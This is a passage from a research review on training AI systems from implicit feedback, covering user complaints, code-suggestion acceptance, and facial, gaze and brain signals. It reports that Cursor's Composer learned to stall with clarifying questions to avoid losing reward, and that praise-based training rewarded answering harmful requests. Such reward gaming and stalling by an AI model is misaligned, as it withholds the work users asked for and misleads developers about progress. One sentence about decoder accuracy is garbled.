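| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped on the short questions in three of four cases but hurt on the complex ones in all four. When the complaints were used, Vicuna scored lower on WildBench after training than the 26.0 it had scored before. Liu and colleagues suggest that the WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

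The simplest method tested encourages answers that drew praise and discourages those that drew complaints. Its results were mixed, and Vicuna's WildBench score fell. Praise was a poor guide partly because some users praised the chatbot for answering harmful requests it should have refused.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback is useful, but the usual way of comparing answers fails to show this. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked models to improve the answers with and without a simulated user's complaint, and repeated the test with complaints from real conversations.

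| Share of problems fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

In the real conversations, however, an AI judge tended to prefer the answers written without the complaint. Even when only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that models are worse at recognising a correction when they couldn't have made it themselves. If so, a judge may miss the cases where the user knew something the model didn't.

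This is a good reason to distrust the AI judges in such comparisons, including the one Liu and colleagues used for WildBench, but it doesn't settle the argument. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revised answers and didn't train a model on them, so they can't rule out that training on complaints makes a model worse at other requests. Their results for real complaints also depend on an automatic check of whether an answer had addressed the complaint. On the same scale as before, the check's agreement with human labels was only 0.24 for real complaints, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

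The same study found that many complaints are only about what one person wants. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a chatbot shouldn't learn to give everyone vegan recipes. A model judged that only 48% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a person who checked a sample of these judgments agreed with 86% of them. The rest of the feedback could still help an assistant that remembers individual users.

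Jin and colleagues try to use both kinds. Their method summarises each user's past conversations into a short description, such as a liking for statistics, and trains the model to use it. They trained a version of Llama, an open model from Meta, to prefer answers rewritten in response to users' complaints. An AI judge playing the user then compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's originals. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after. When the model rewrote the answers without seeing the complaints, it still won 46.3%, so the complaints account for about 6 of the 20 points gained.

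The improvement also depended on filtering out poor rewrites and low-quality examples, which Jin and colleagues did with existing reward models. Training raised the win rate by 23.4 points with this filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. This may partly explain why Liu's results were worse. It also means that the choice of which feedback to learn from depended largely on other models rather than on the users.

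WildFeedback shows a similar pattern. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write answers that followed the preferences in users' feedback, then trained smaller models to produce answers more like these than like the original ones. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the win rate of Microsoft's Phi 3 rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. But it rose to 32.5% without the feedback, when the training data were pairs of GPT-4o answers ranked by GPT-4o. Qwen 2, an open model from Alibaba, did slightly better with that data than with the feedback.

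Ten participants in Jin's study also compared answers in real conversations, and they preferred the trained models to the original Llama about 73% of the time. But the participants hadn't written the messages themselves, so they had to guess what the users wanted. They also compared the trained models only with the original, so we can't tell from their choices how much of the improvement came from the complaints.

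### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Programming assistants get simpler feedback, because the user either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The company records each decision and trains on it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe the system, which handles over 400 million requests a day, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

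Suggestions can interrupt people in much the same way as questions, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on whether further suggestions are possible elsewhere in the code.

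During training, the model tries different suggestions, and those that earn more reward become more likely. The method requires data from the current version of the model, because users' responses to an older version don't show how they would respond to the new one. Cursor therefore releases updated versions throughout the day, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect responses to it.

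The version that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people used the editor about as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Programmers seem to have kept the suggestions they wanted and seen fewer that they didn't. For example, if they had accepted 30% of suggestions before, the number they rejected would have fallen by about 30%.

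This is good evidence that implicit feedback can reduce interruptions in a widely used product, although the figure comes from the company itself. A higher acceptance rate may not mean better code, because a model could also raise the rate by offering only short, obvious completions and nothing when the programmer most needs help.

Rejections can also be ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system built on an open-source programming assistant. The system records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It therefore records one even when the programmer is still reading a long suggestion or has stepped away.

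Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that after this training, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some of those questions were presumably useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. Cursor's staff noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

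## What can an agent learn from faces, gaze and brain signals?

A user may frown at a chatbot's answer without editing it or replying. Passive sensing can detect such reactions, but they are brief and have many possible causes, and most experiments so far are small.

### From reaction to reward

Systems that learn from reactions mostly work in the same way:

1. A sensor records the person's face, gaze or brain activity while an agent acts.
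2. Software works out which of the agent's actions the person was reacting to.
3. A decoder, which is a model trained on earlier recordings, turns the reaction into a probability, such as an 80% chance that the person noticed an error.
4. The software converts the probability into a reward, and the agent learns to choose actions that earn more of it.

To train the decoder, researchers need reactions whose meaning they already know. So they usually decide in advance which actions are good and make sure the participants know too.

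For the last step, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use a simple formula:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

Here p is the probability that the person noticed an error, and α sets how much the reaction counts. Before weighting, an 80% probability gives −0.3 and a 10% probability gives +0.4. When the decoder can't distinguish an error from no error, it outputs 50%, which adds nothing. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used 1 − p instead, so the agent earned half a point even at 50%. In a task that ended as soon as the agent succeeded, this would reward it for delaying success.

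Delay makes it hard to match reactions to actions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed people watching a simulated taxi and found that facial reactions tended to occur between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. People can react early because they see the taxi heading for a parked car. A robot arm that gets 40 commands a second receives 256 in that 6.4-second window, and only a few may have caused the reaction. Brain responses to errors are faster, but matching them to actions still requires knowing when the error became visible, which may be unclear when an arm drifts slowly towards the wrong jar.

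Individual differences make every step harder. Eye trackers must be calibrated for each person, and some people react later than others. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and the same error produces a stronger brain response in some people than in others. A decoder that works well for one person may therefore produce rewards that are mostly noise for another.

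Even a fairly accurate decoder can raise many false alarms. Suppose it classifies 75% of errors and 75% of correct actions accurately, and one action in ten is an error. In 1,000 actions it will flag 75 real errors and 225 correct actions, so three in four alarms are false. The agent can still learn if it sees many reactions and the decoder's mistakes are random. When good and bad actions are equally common, a decoder that is right 73% of the time is as informative as one reach for the cheese by the cook with β = 1. But if someone always frowns when concentrating and the decoder reads this as disapproval, more data will make the agent more confident in the wrong conclusion.

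### Faces

Cui and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn from the faces of people who aren't trying to teach it. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers started with $12 in poker chips, won or lost chips according to the taxi's earnings, and exchanged the rest for a gift card, so they had a stake in how it did. The researchers told them that a camera would record their reactions for research, but not that software would learn from those reactions. The taxi switched repeatedly and at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, which gave people plenty to react to.

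Because of the payments, the researchers knew what each event was worth to the viewer and could label the recordings accordingly.

Six of the researchers first tried to read the faces themselves. They watched each viewer's face next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three objects from best to worst. On average, they put about 60% of object pairs in the right order (a rank correlation of 0.21), compared with 50% for guessing. The best researcher got 78% right and the worst 41%, and only the best did significantly better than chance.

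The software measured facial muscle activity and head movements in the video, and a neural network estimated the probability that the viewer had just seen each of the three payoffs. The system combined these estimates over many events. Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock, and the network estimates a 20% chance that the viewer saw +6 and a 40% chance each for −1 and −5. If the system started with equal odds for the three payoffs, its probability that roadblocks are the valuable object falls from 33% to 20%. Two more such reactions lower it to 11% and then 6%.

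The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on rounds held out of training, though these rounds involved the same 17 viewers. In a harder, live test with ten new viewers, the taxi updated its estimate from the viewer's face as it drove and changed its route to suit. With nine of the ten, it earned more than a taxi driving at random. With seven, the ranking it ended up rating most likely led to the best driving. Guessing would have achieved this with about three viewers, if any ranking with passengers on top counts.

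This is good evidence that faces carry usable information, and the software needed no calibration for the new viewers. It also worked to some extent on a different task, where 14 of the original viewers watched a robot arm sort cans from other objects. When the researchers pooled the viewers' reactions, the network's ranking of eight arm movements correlated with the correct ranking at 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

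Viewers smiled a lot, but their smiles weren't strongly linked to either good or bad events. Cui and colleagues point out that several earlier systems had treated smiles as approval. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, typically about a second and a half later. Reactions to a $1 loss and a $5 loss were also very similar, so a face may show that something went wrong but not how much it mattered. A robot would have trouble telling a cook who slightly prefers sauce first from one who strongly dislikes any other order.

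Li and colleagues also recorded visitors' faces in their museum study, where visitors trained Mario by pressing keys. They then used a neural network to predict from a visitor's face whether the visitor was giving reward or punishment. The predictions were more accurate for visitors who had been told to use their facial expressions, and in a simulation an agent could learn from the predicted feedback alone. But a person who smiles to train Mario is giving explicit feedback, even though a camera records it, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary reactions than the taxi experiment.

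In both studies, people had little to look at besides the agent. A cook who frowns while a robot hands over the cheese may be reacting to something else, such as an onion. Before learning from a reaction, a system would have to work out whether the agent caused it, which Cui and colleagues name as the next problem to solve.

### Where people look

Gaze helps with this problem because it shows what a person is attending to. Whether they like what they see is harder to tell.

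People choosing between pictures tend to look longer at the one they choose. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, showed 30 people pairs of AI-generated images and tracked their eyes while they picked the better one. Each person judged 60 pairs and took 11 seconds per pair on average. For most of that time, they divided their gaze about equally between the images. About a second before they pressed a key, their gaze began to shift toward the image they chose, and when they pressed it, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time.

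A program using only where someone had looked last predicted which image they chose with 76% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Without the last look, it used measures such as viewing time and the number of returns to each image, and its accuracy fell to 68%. The researchers tested it on people whose data it hadn't trained on, so it needed no examples of a new person's choices. Each person only had to look at nine points on the screen to calibrate the eye tracker.

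Participants looked at the images they chose only slightly longer than the others, 2.30 seconds versus 2.13. They were also answering a preference query, so the eye tracker mostly predicted a choice they were about to state anyway. Someone browsing without having to choose might never show the final shift in gaze.

Gaze may be more useful for judging how far to trust an answer. Unsure people switched between the images 0.38 times a second, compared with 0.31 for confident people. The number of switches predicted with 66% accuracy whether someone would report high confidence, compared with 58% for response time alone and 55% for always guessing the more common category. A system could use this to assume a lower β for hesitant answers without asking people how sure they were.

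With text, longer looks can signal rejection rather than preference. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked 24 people's eyes as they read pairs of chatbot answers, one after the other, and chose between them. People spent more time per word on the rejected answers and looked at each word more often. They may have been struggling with clumsy sentences or checking suspicious claims. The preferred answers were also longer, so people may simply have skimmed more of them.

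The effect was small. If the differences within pairs followed a bell curve, someone who always guessed that the faster-read answer was preferred would be right about 58% of the time. The preference labels came from the people who originally rated these answers for a public dataset, not from the 24 readers, so a reader's gaze may be more strongly linked to their own choice than this analysis shows.

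The two findings are compatible, because one concerns total time on a picture and the other concerns time per word. But a system trained on pictures to treat longer looks as approval could easily be wrong about text.

Text also requires more precise tracking. In the image study, the eye tracker was off by 0.76 degrees on average, or about 8 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. An error this size hardly matters for two large pictures, but it can place a reader's gaze on the wrong line. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had to correct for vertical drift, and measured the error by having people look at a cross before each answer.

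### Reward models with predicted gaze

Since 2024, researchers have also added gaze to the reward models used to train chatbots. The best-documented method is GazeReward, which Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) describe in *Seeing Eye to AI*. It uses predicted gaze rather than recordings of people reading the answers. A separate model predicts from the text how long a typical reader would look at each word, and the reward model gets these predictions along with the text. It then learns, as usual, to score the preferred answer in each pair higher.

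The table compares reward models that used only text with the best versions that also used predicted gaze. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher, so guessing would get 50%. OASST1 and HelpSteer2 are public collections of rated chatbot answers.

| Base model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with predicted gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with predicted gaze |
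|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 71.5 | 53.3 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 70.2 | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 54.1 | 58.7 |

Picking the best of several versions exaggerates the gains a little, but every version beat text alone. On a third test, RewardBench, Mistral's score rose by 47%, from 41.2 to 60.5. That gain is less impressive than it sounds because the text-only model did worse than random guessing.

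Predicted gaze can't reveal anything about a particular user, because the software computes it from the same text the reward model already has. It may help by pointing a small model towards the words that matter. This is a way to build better reward models, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could learn what someone wants by watching their eyes. One of the two gaze predictors had also learned from only about 800 sentences of ordinary reading. The 24-person study tested this predictor on the answers its participants had read, and it reproduced the difference between preferred and rejected answers only weakly. For the answers on which participants were unanimous, it showed no significant difference.

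Readers of English take in about 14 or 15 letters to the right of the point they are looking at, but only 3 or 4 to the left. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* by spreading each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours. How far it spread in each direction was learned during training. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on OASST1 rose from 69.2% to 74.8%.

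The 69.2% came from a version that already used predicted gaze, so the experiment doesn't show how much gaze adds to text. The resemblance to human vision doesn't seem to matter much either. Spreading the reading time equally in both directions gave 74.2%, and on HelpSteer2 the best spread was wider on the left. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading the values smooths out errors in the predictions, which would help regardless of how people read.

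Recorded gaze has had a smaller role. Kiegeland and colleagues (2024) used real eye-tracking data to build preference pairs for a model that generates text with a particular sentiment. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues consider that method too specific to its task and dataset for general use.

### Error signals from the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. When someone notices a mistake, whether their own or a machine's, a characteristic change called an error-related potential usually follows within a second. People produce it without trying and can't easily fake it to be polite. But a single response is weak compared with other brain activity, so a decoder will miss some errors and flag others that didn't happen.

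An error-related potential shows that something differed from what the person expected or intended. If a robot hands the cook cheese when the cook was expecting sauce, the cook's brain may produce this signal. After a few pizzas, the cook may start to expect the cheese, and the signal could fade even though the cook still prefers sauce.

Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) used brain responses of this kind in *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*. People watched a cursor jump around a grid with a marked target. The cursor moved at random at first. A decoder, calibrated to each person beforehand, used their EEG to estimate whether each move matched their expectations. The system made directions that got favourable responses more likely, and the cursor headed increasingly towards the target. The participants didn't know they were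 influencing it.

This is one of the clearest demonstrations of the idea, because the system learned live from a signal that people weren't deliberately giving. The brain response also grew with the size of the deviation from what people expected, so it carried more information than a simple "right" or "wrong". But the researchers had chosen the target, so the system learned where people knew the cursor was supposed to go, which is easier than learning what they would like. The task was also easier because the grid had few possible moves and each happened at a definite moment.

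### Robot arms and recorded brains

In 2025, Kim and colleagues applied error-related potentials to a much harder task. In Kim, Shin and Lee's experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and put it down at a goal without hitting the objects in between. The researchers trained it with three kinds of reward:

- A sparse reward gave points only for completing the task and took some away for collisions.
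- A dense reward added points for staying close to an ideal path that the researchers had defined.
- The EEG reward added the decoder's output to signals such as success and collisions.

| Reward | Success midway through training | Success late in training | Path efficiency late in training (1 = ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1% | 0% | 0.60 |
| EEG | 17% | 39% | 0.59 |
| Dense | 25% | 54% | 0.74 |

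The arm learned almost nothing with the sparse reward and did clearly better with the EEG reward. Kim and colleagues call the EEG reward's results comparable to the dense reward's, but the arm succeeded about a quarter less often with the EEG reward and took less direct routes. Results also varied widely between training runs and between the people whose EEG the researchers used.

The EEG came from an older dataset by Ehrlich and Cheng (2019), who had recorded 12 people with 32 electrodes while they watched a different robot. Kim and colleagues replayed these recordings during the arm's training as if the people were watching it live. The decoder was between 70% and 90% accurate for most of the 12, but barely better than chance for some. It needed no calibration to each person, because the researchers trained it on the other 11.

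Replaying brain responses recorded years earlier limits what the experiment can show, because the simulated arm's movements can't have caused those responses. Software therefore had to choose which recording to play after each movement, and neither of the 2025 papers explains the rule. If it played an error recording whenever the arm did something wrong, then it already had a way to identify errors, and the EEG only added noise to that information. The experiment would still show that an arm can learn from a reward as noisy as a real decoder's, but not that the arm had learned anyone's preferences.

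Kim and colleagues interpret the less direct routes as a sign that the arm was following people's implicit wishes, such as keeping well clear of obstacles. But they didn't measure those wishes, and the people in the recordings had never seen the arm or its obstacles. The arm trained without EEG also took equally indirect routes.

Kim, Shin and Jang used the same recordings and a similar task, but trained the arm for longer. With the sparse reward it succeeded 22% of the time, so the earlier 0% had partly reflected a lack of training. Adding EEG with a weight (α) of 0.3 raised success to 37%. A weight of 0.5 lowered it to 14%, worse than using no EEG, although the arm also had fewer collisions. Kim and colleagues think that too much weight on a noisy error signal makes the arm overcautious. But in the experiment with the dense reward, the largest weight they tried, 0.7, had worked best. The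 two experiments converted the decoder's output into reward differently, which may be part of the reason. A designer can't simply copy the best weight from one system to another. Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), reports the earlier experiment with the same figures, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Satisfaction with generated images

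In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to decode satisfaction instead of error. An image generator produces a picture from a written prompt, and a decoder estimates from the user's EEG whether they are satisfied. If the estimated chance of satisfaction is below 50%, a language model compares the picture with the original prompt, rewrites the prompt and has the generator try again, up to five times. The EEG doesn't show what the user dislikes, so the language model has to guess what to change.

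To train the decoder, ten healthy people each rated 130 images as satisfying or not while wearing a 64-electrode EEG cap. The best decoder, pretrained on a large collection of other EEG recordings, was right 80.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A smaller network trained from scratch reached 70.2%. The researchers had people rate each image twice and discarded inconsistent answers, so the accuracy applies to fairly clear opinions. They also report that the decoder's performance is still limited when they haven't calibrated it to the individual.

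This study comes closer to measuring preference than the robot experiments, because people rated whether an image satisfied them. But many prompts tested whether the generator could follow instructions, such as drawing exactly seven ice cubes and three coins. Someone who is unsatisfied with six ice cubes is mostly noticing an error. The prompts also covered matters of taste, but the overall accuracy doesn't show how well the decoder handled those.

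The researchers checked that the decoder wasn't just detecting which button people were preparing to press. It was most accurate between one and two seconds before the press, and less accurate just before it. Ignoring the electrodes over the brain areas that control movement made little difference, while ignoring those at the front of the head reduced accuracy to 75.9%. This suggests that the decoder was mostly detecting people's evaluation of the image.

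Five people then judged the full system's results with seven image generators. With GPT-4o's image generator, they were satisfied with 65% of the first images and 92% of the final ones. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model, the share rose from 3% to 28%.

Some of these gains come from rejecting bad images rather than from better prompts. Suppose rewriting the prompt did nothing, and each new GPT-4o image had the same 65% chance of satisfying the user. If a decoder judged 80% of good images and 80% of bad ones correctly, about 88% of the images it accepted would satisfy the user. The rewriting may therefore have added only a few points for GPT-4o, though it probably did more for Stable Diffusion XL, where the same calculation gives 12%.

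It is also unclear how much the EEG contributed, because Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first ones. A language model that kept revising the prompt without any signal from the user might have done nearly as well. To find out, the researchers would have to compare the system with and without EEG, allowing the same number of attempts for each.

For most people, a button would do the same job more accurately and without a cap of electrodes. Zhang and colleagues intend the decoder for people who can't easily speak or type, such as those with the motor neurone disease ALS. However, they trained it on EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before each button press. Someone who can't press a button would need another way to give the ratings that calibrate the decoder and to mark when they gave each one.

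## Do implicit signals reduce the teaching people have to do?

Implicit signals can help an agent learn more from the same amount of teaching, but there is much less evidence that they lead people to teach less. Most experiments measure how well the agent learns, and few researchers ask people whether teaching it was any easier. In the pizza experiment by Candon and colleagues, the robot could learn both from the buttons a cook pressed and from what the cook did anyway.

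### How the pizza robot combines feedback

The robot fetches ingredients and the cook assembles the pizza. Both know which toppings the pizza should have, but the robot doesn't know how the cook likes to work. The model represents these preferences with eight weights. Six concern the order of ingredients, such as cheese before sauce, and two concern how many ingredients may be on the counter at once.

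Candon and colleagues assume that the same weights apply to both partners. A cook who wants cheese before sauce will put the cheese on first and want the robot to bring it first. Without this assumption, the robot could learn how the cook behaves but not how to behave itself. The assumption is reasonable for the order of ingredients but not for every preference. For example, someone who likes to chop quickly may not want a robot arm moving at the same speed beside them.

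Every action has a value, which depends on how much it advances the pizza and how well it fits the cook's preferences. Each piece of feedback divides the possible actions into an accepted set and a rejected set:

| Feedback | Accepted set | Rejected set |
|---|---|---|
| The cook presses the approval button | What the robot just did | Everything else the robot could have done |
| The cook presses the disapproval button | Everything else the robot could have done | What the robot just did |
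| The cook does something, such as adding cheese | What the cook just did | Everything else the cook could have done |

The software then calculates how probable the feedback would be for a given set of weights:

P(feedback) = sum of exp(β × value) over the accepted set / the same sum over both sets

This extends the usual choice rule from single options to sets. The software multiplies the probabilities of all the feedback so far and looks for the weights that make the product largest. It uses one β for button presses and another for the cook's own actions, so one kind of feedback can count more than the other.

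Suppose the robot can bring sauce, cheese or mushrooms, and the cook values one option, either cheese first or sauce first, one unit more than the other two. Both βs are 1, and the robot starts with even odds between the two preferences. It brings the sauce, and the cook presses the disapproval button. The probability of this is 0.79 if the cook prefers cheese first and 0.42 if the cook prefers sauce first, so the robot's estimate that the cook prefers cheese first rises from 50% to 65%. With all three ingredients on the counter, the cook then picks up the cheese. The probability of this is 0.58 if the cook prefers cheese first and 0.21 if the cook prefers sauce first, so the estimate rises to 83%.

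Approval would have counted for more than disapproval, which implies only that something else would have been better. If the cook had approved of the sauce, the estimate for sauce would have risen to 73%, because the formula assumes that the cook judged it better than both alternatives. That is a strong assumption, since people may press the button for anything acceptable.

The real software must find eight weights instead of comparing two possibilities. It starts with random guesses, adjusts each one to make the feedback more probable, and uses their average as its estimate.

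The robot never asks the cook about their preferences in this experiment, and the cook presses the buttons only when they want to. The experiment therefore tests whether implicit feedback adds to the feedback people volunteer, not whether it can replace questions.

### Simulated cooks

Candon and colleagues first simulated 100 collaborations of ten pizzas each and gave each cook a randomly chosen preference. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the estimated weights and the true ones, so 0 would be perfect. After ten pizzas, the average error was 0.25 with buttons only, 0.24 with the cook's actions only, and 0.15 with both.

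The near tie between buttons and actions is a little misleading because these averages cover three values of β. At the lowest, 0.1, the error with buttons only was 0.44 because the robot treated the presses as almost random, although the simulated cook never pressed the wrong button. The reported averages imply that at the other two values, the error averaged about 0.16 with buttons and 0.22 with actions. Buttons were therefore the better source when the robot treated the presses as less random. Adding the cook's actions to the buttons at those two values still cut the error by nearly half, to 0.08 and 0.09.

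The simulated cook pressed a button at every step, so the simulation can't show how many presses the cook's actions could have replaced. Researchers could find out by removing presses until the combined method did no better than the full set of presses alone.

A second simulation tested the effect of a wrong β. The cooks chose their actions at β = 1 or β = 10, and the robot assumed either the right value or the other one. A wrong β for the cook's actions increased the error significantly, especially when the robot assumed an erratic cook was reliable. A robot that overestimates β can treat a single slip as conclusive, whereas underestimating β mostly slows learning.

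Underrating the button presses did less harm, raising the average error from 0.10 to 0.12. But using the right β for the buttons didn't make up for using the wrong one for the actions. Learning from people's actions therefore depends on a fairly good estimate of how consistent those actions are.

### Real cooks

Candon and colleagues then had 21 people, mostly students, make pizzas with a real robot arm. Each person chose a preference from a list, and the experimenter talked them through hypothetical situations to make sure they understood it. They made three pizzas, and a second, smaller robot occasionally reminded them to use the feedback buttons.

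| What the software learned from | Error in the weights | Share of robot actions that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| The cook's actions only | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |

The researchers calculated the last column by simulating a robot that followed the learned weights and counting the actions that didn't fit the cook's true preference. Learning from both sources instead of buttons alone would have prevented about ten wrong actions in every hundred. But even the best version would have got a third of its actions wrong, so these cooks would have had much more teaching to do.

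The trend is weak, and the overall difference in error between the three methods wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). Learning only from the buttons was significantly worse than the average of all three, but the researchers didn't compare the methods directly, and they advise caution. Adding the buttons to the cook's actions slightly increased the share of wrong robot actions, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

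The software also did its learning afterwards, on recorded data. None of the cooks worked with a robot that had adapted to them, so they couldn't have noticed whether they had less teaching to do. They all had the buttons and heard the reminders, even when the software later learned only from their actions. The researchers compared learning error, not annoyance, time or the number of button presses people needed. People who have just rehearsed a preference with an experimenter probably follow it more consistently than they would at home, which makes their actions easier to interpret.

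In *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, a dissertation that includes this experiment, Candon (2026) describes the goal as using more feedback without adding to people's teaching burden. That goal is more modest than reducing the burden and fits the results better. If the trend is real, a robot can learn more from a session that people were going to have anyway.

People can spend longer teaching a robot even when each signal takes less time to give. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people used two interfaces to design signals for a robot. One asked them preference queries. The other let them search through possible behaviours and try the appealing ones on the robot, and it used their choices of what to try as feedback. A query took 27 seconds on average and an exploratory action took 9, but people spent 415 seconds with the queries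 and 654 seconds with the search. The extra time is a burden if people have to search only to supply the robot with data, but not if they want to look around, as many did to find out what the robot could do.

### Robots that notice when something is wrong

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, did measure how people felt about a robot that read their reactions. They had 28 people build a bench from pipes with a robot arm and then direct it in packing a warehouse order. The arm was programmed to make mistakes, such as fetching the wrong pipe or putting a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies. For half of the participants, the arm waited for them to report a mistake. For the other half, it also watched and listened for reactions:

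1. Software tracked the person's facial muscles on camera, and flagged a possible mistake if more than half of the last four seconds looked like a reaction to one. A language model did the same for remarks such as "you missed it".
2. The software ignored the flag unless the arm was moving or had moved in the last three seconds.
3. The arm paused and the robot asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?"
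4. If the person said that something was wrong, the robot apologised and corrected it. If they said all was well, the software became less sensitive to their face for a while.

| | Robot that waited | Robot that read reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to detect a mistake, bench | 11.22 | 8.98 |
| Seconds to detect a mistake, packing | 6.74 | 4.78 |
| Mistakes first detected from reactions, bench | n/a | 38.5% |
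| Mistakes first detected from reactions, packing | n/a | 53.8% |
| Satisfaction with how it handled mistakes, bench (median, 7 = best) | 5 | 6.25 |
| Quality as a teammate, bench (median, 7 = best) | 4.44 | 5.22 |

The robot that read people's reactions detected mistakes about two seconds sooner, and people liked it better. It was faster partly because people reported mistakes sooner. In the packing task, those with this robot reported mistakes after 4.04 seconds, at least as quickly as the software detected their reactions, while the others took 6.74 seconds. The robot's questions may have encouraged people to speak up. One participant wasn't sure the robot could fix a mistake and hadn't planned to report it until the robot asked how things were going.

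The saving in effort is harder to judge. People still reported about three in five mistakes themselves while building the bench, and nearly half while packing. For the rest, they answered a yes-or-no question, which is easier than describing what went wrong but still interrupts them. False alarms added more questions.

Participants responded well even to these unnecessary questions. One said that being asked made the robot feel like a teammate, and another, who felt uncomfortable telling the robot it was wrong, was relieved when it noticed by itself. In the experiment with the robot Simon, teachers also enjoyed sessions with questions more than those without. The good ratings may have come from the questions rather than from the face reading. A third group, with a robot that asked the same questions at random moments, would have helped separate the two effects.

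Each participant also had only one session of about 50 minutes. A robot that stops and asks if everything is all right whenever someone grimaces might be less welcome after a few weeks. Stiber and colleagues expect that people's reactions may also change as they get used to a robot, which would make those reactions harder to detect.

### Watching instead of steering

Brain signals could in principle replace even the yes-or-no answer. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines infrared light through the forehead to track blood flow in the front of the brain. The signal lags five to seven seconds behind events, but it is less disrupted by movement than EEG is.

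They recorded blood flow in 25 people during tasks with three programs: a simulated robot arm that had to move a cube, a spacecraft landing game, and Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly between pipes. In passive tasks, people watched the program play well at first and then badly. In active tasks, they controlled it themselves. A decoder then estimated the quality of play from their blood flow. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

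| Tested on | Good or bad play | Good, poor or terrible play |
|---|---|---|
| The people it had trained on | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| New people | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| New people, after training on about 20% of their data | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

For new people, the decoder did no better than guessing. Calibrating it with some of their own data improved its scores. The researchers report gains of 17% and 41%, though the scores in the paper work out to about 13% and 42%. These gains are relative to scores at or below chance, so even after calibration the decoder could barely tell good play from bad.

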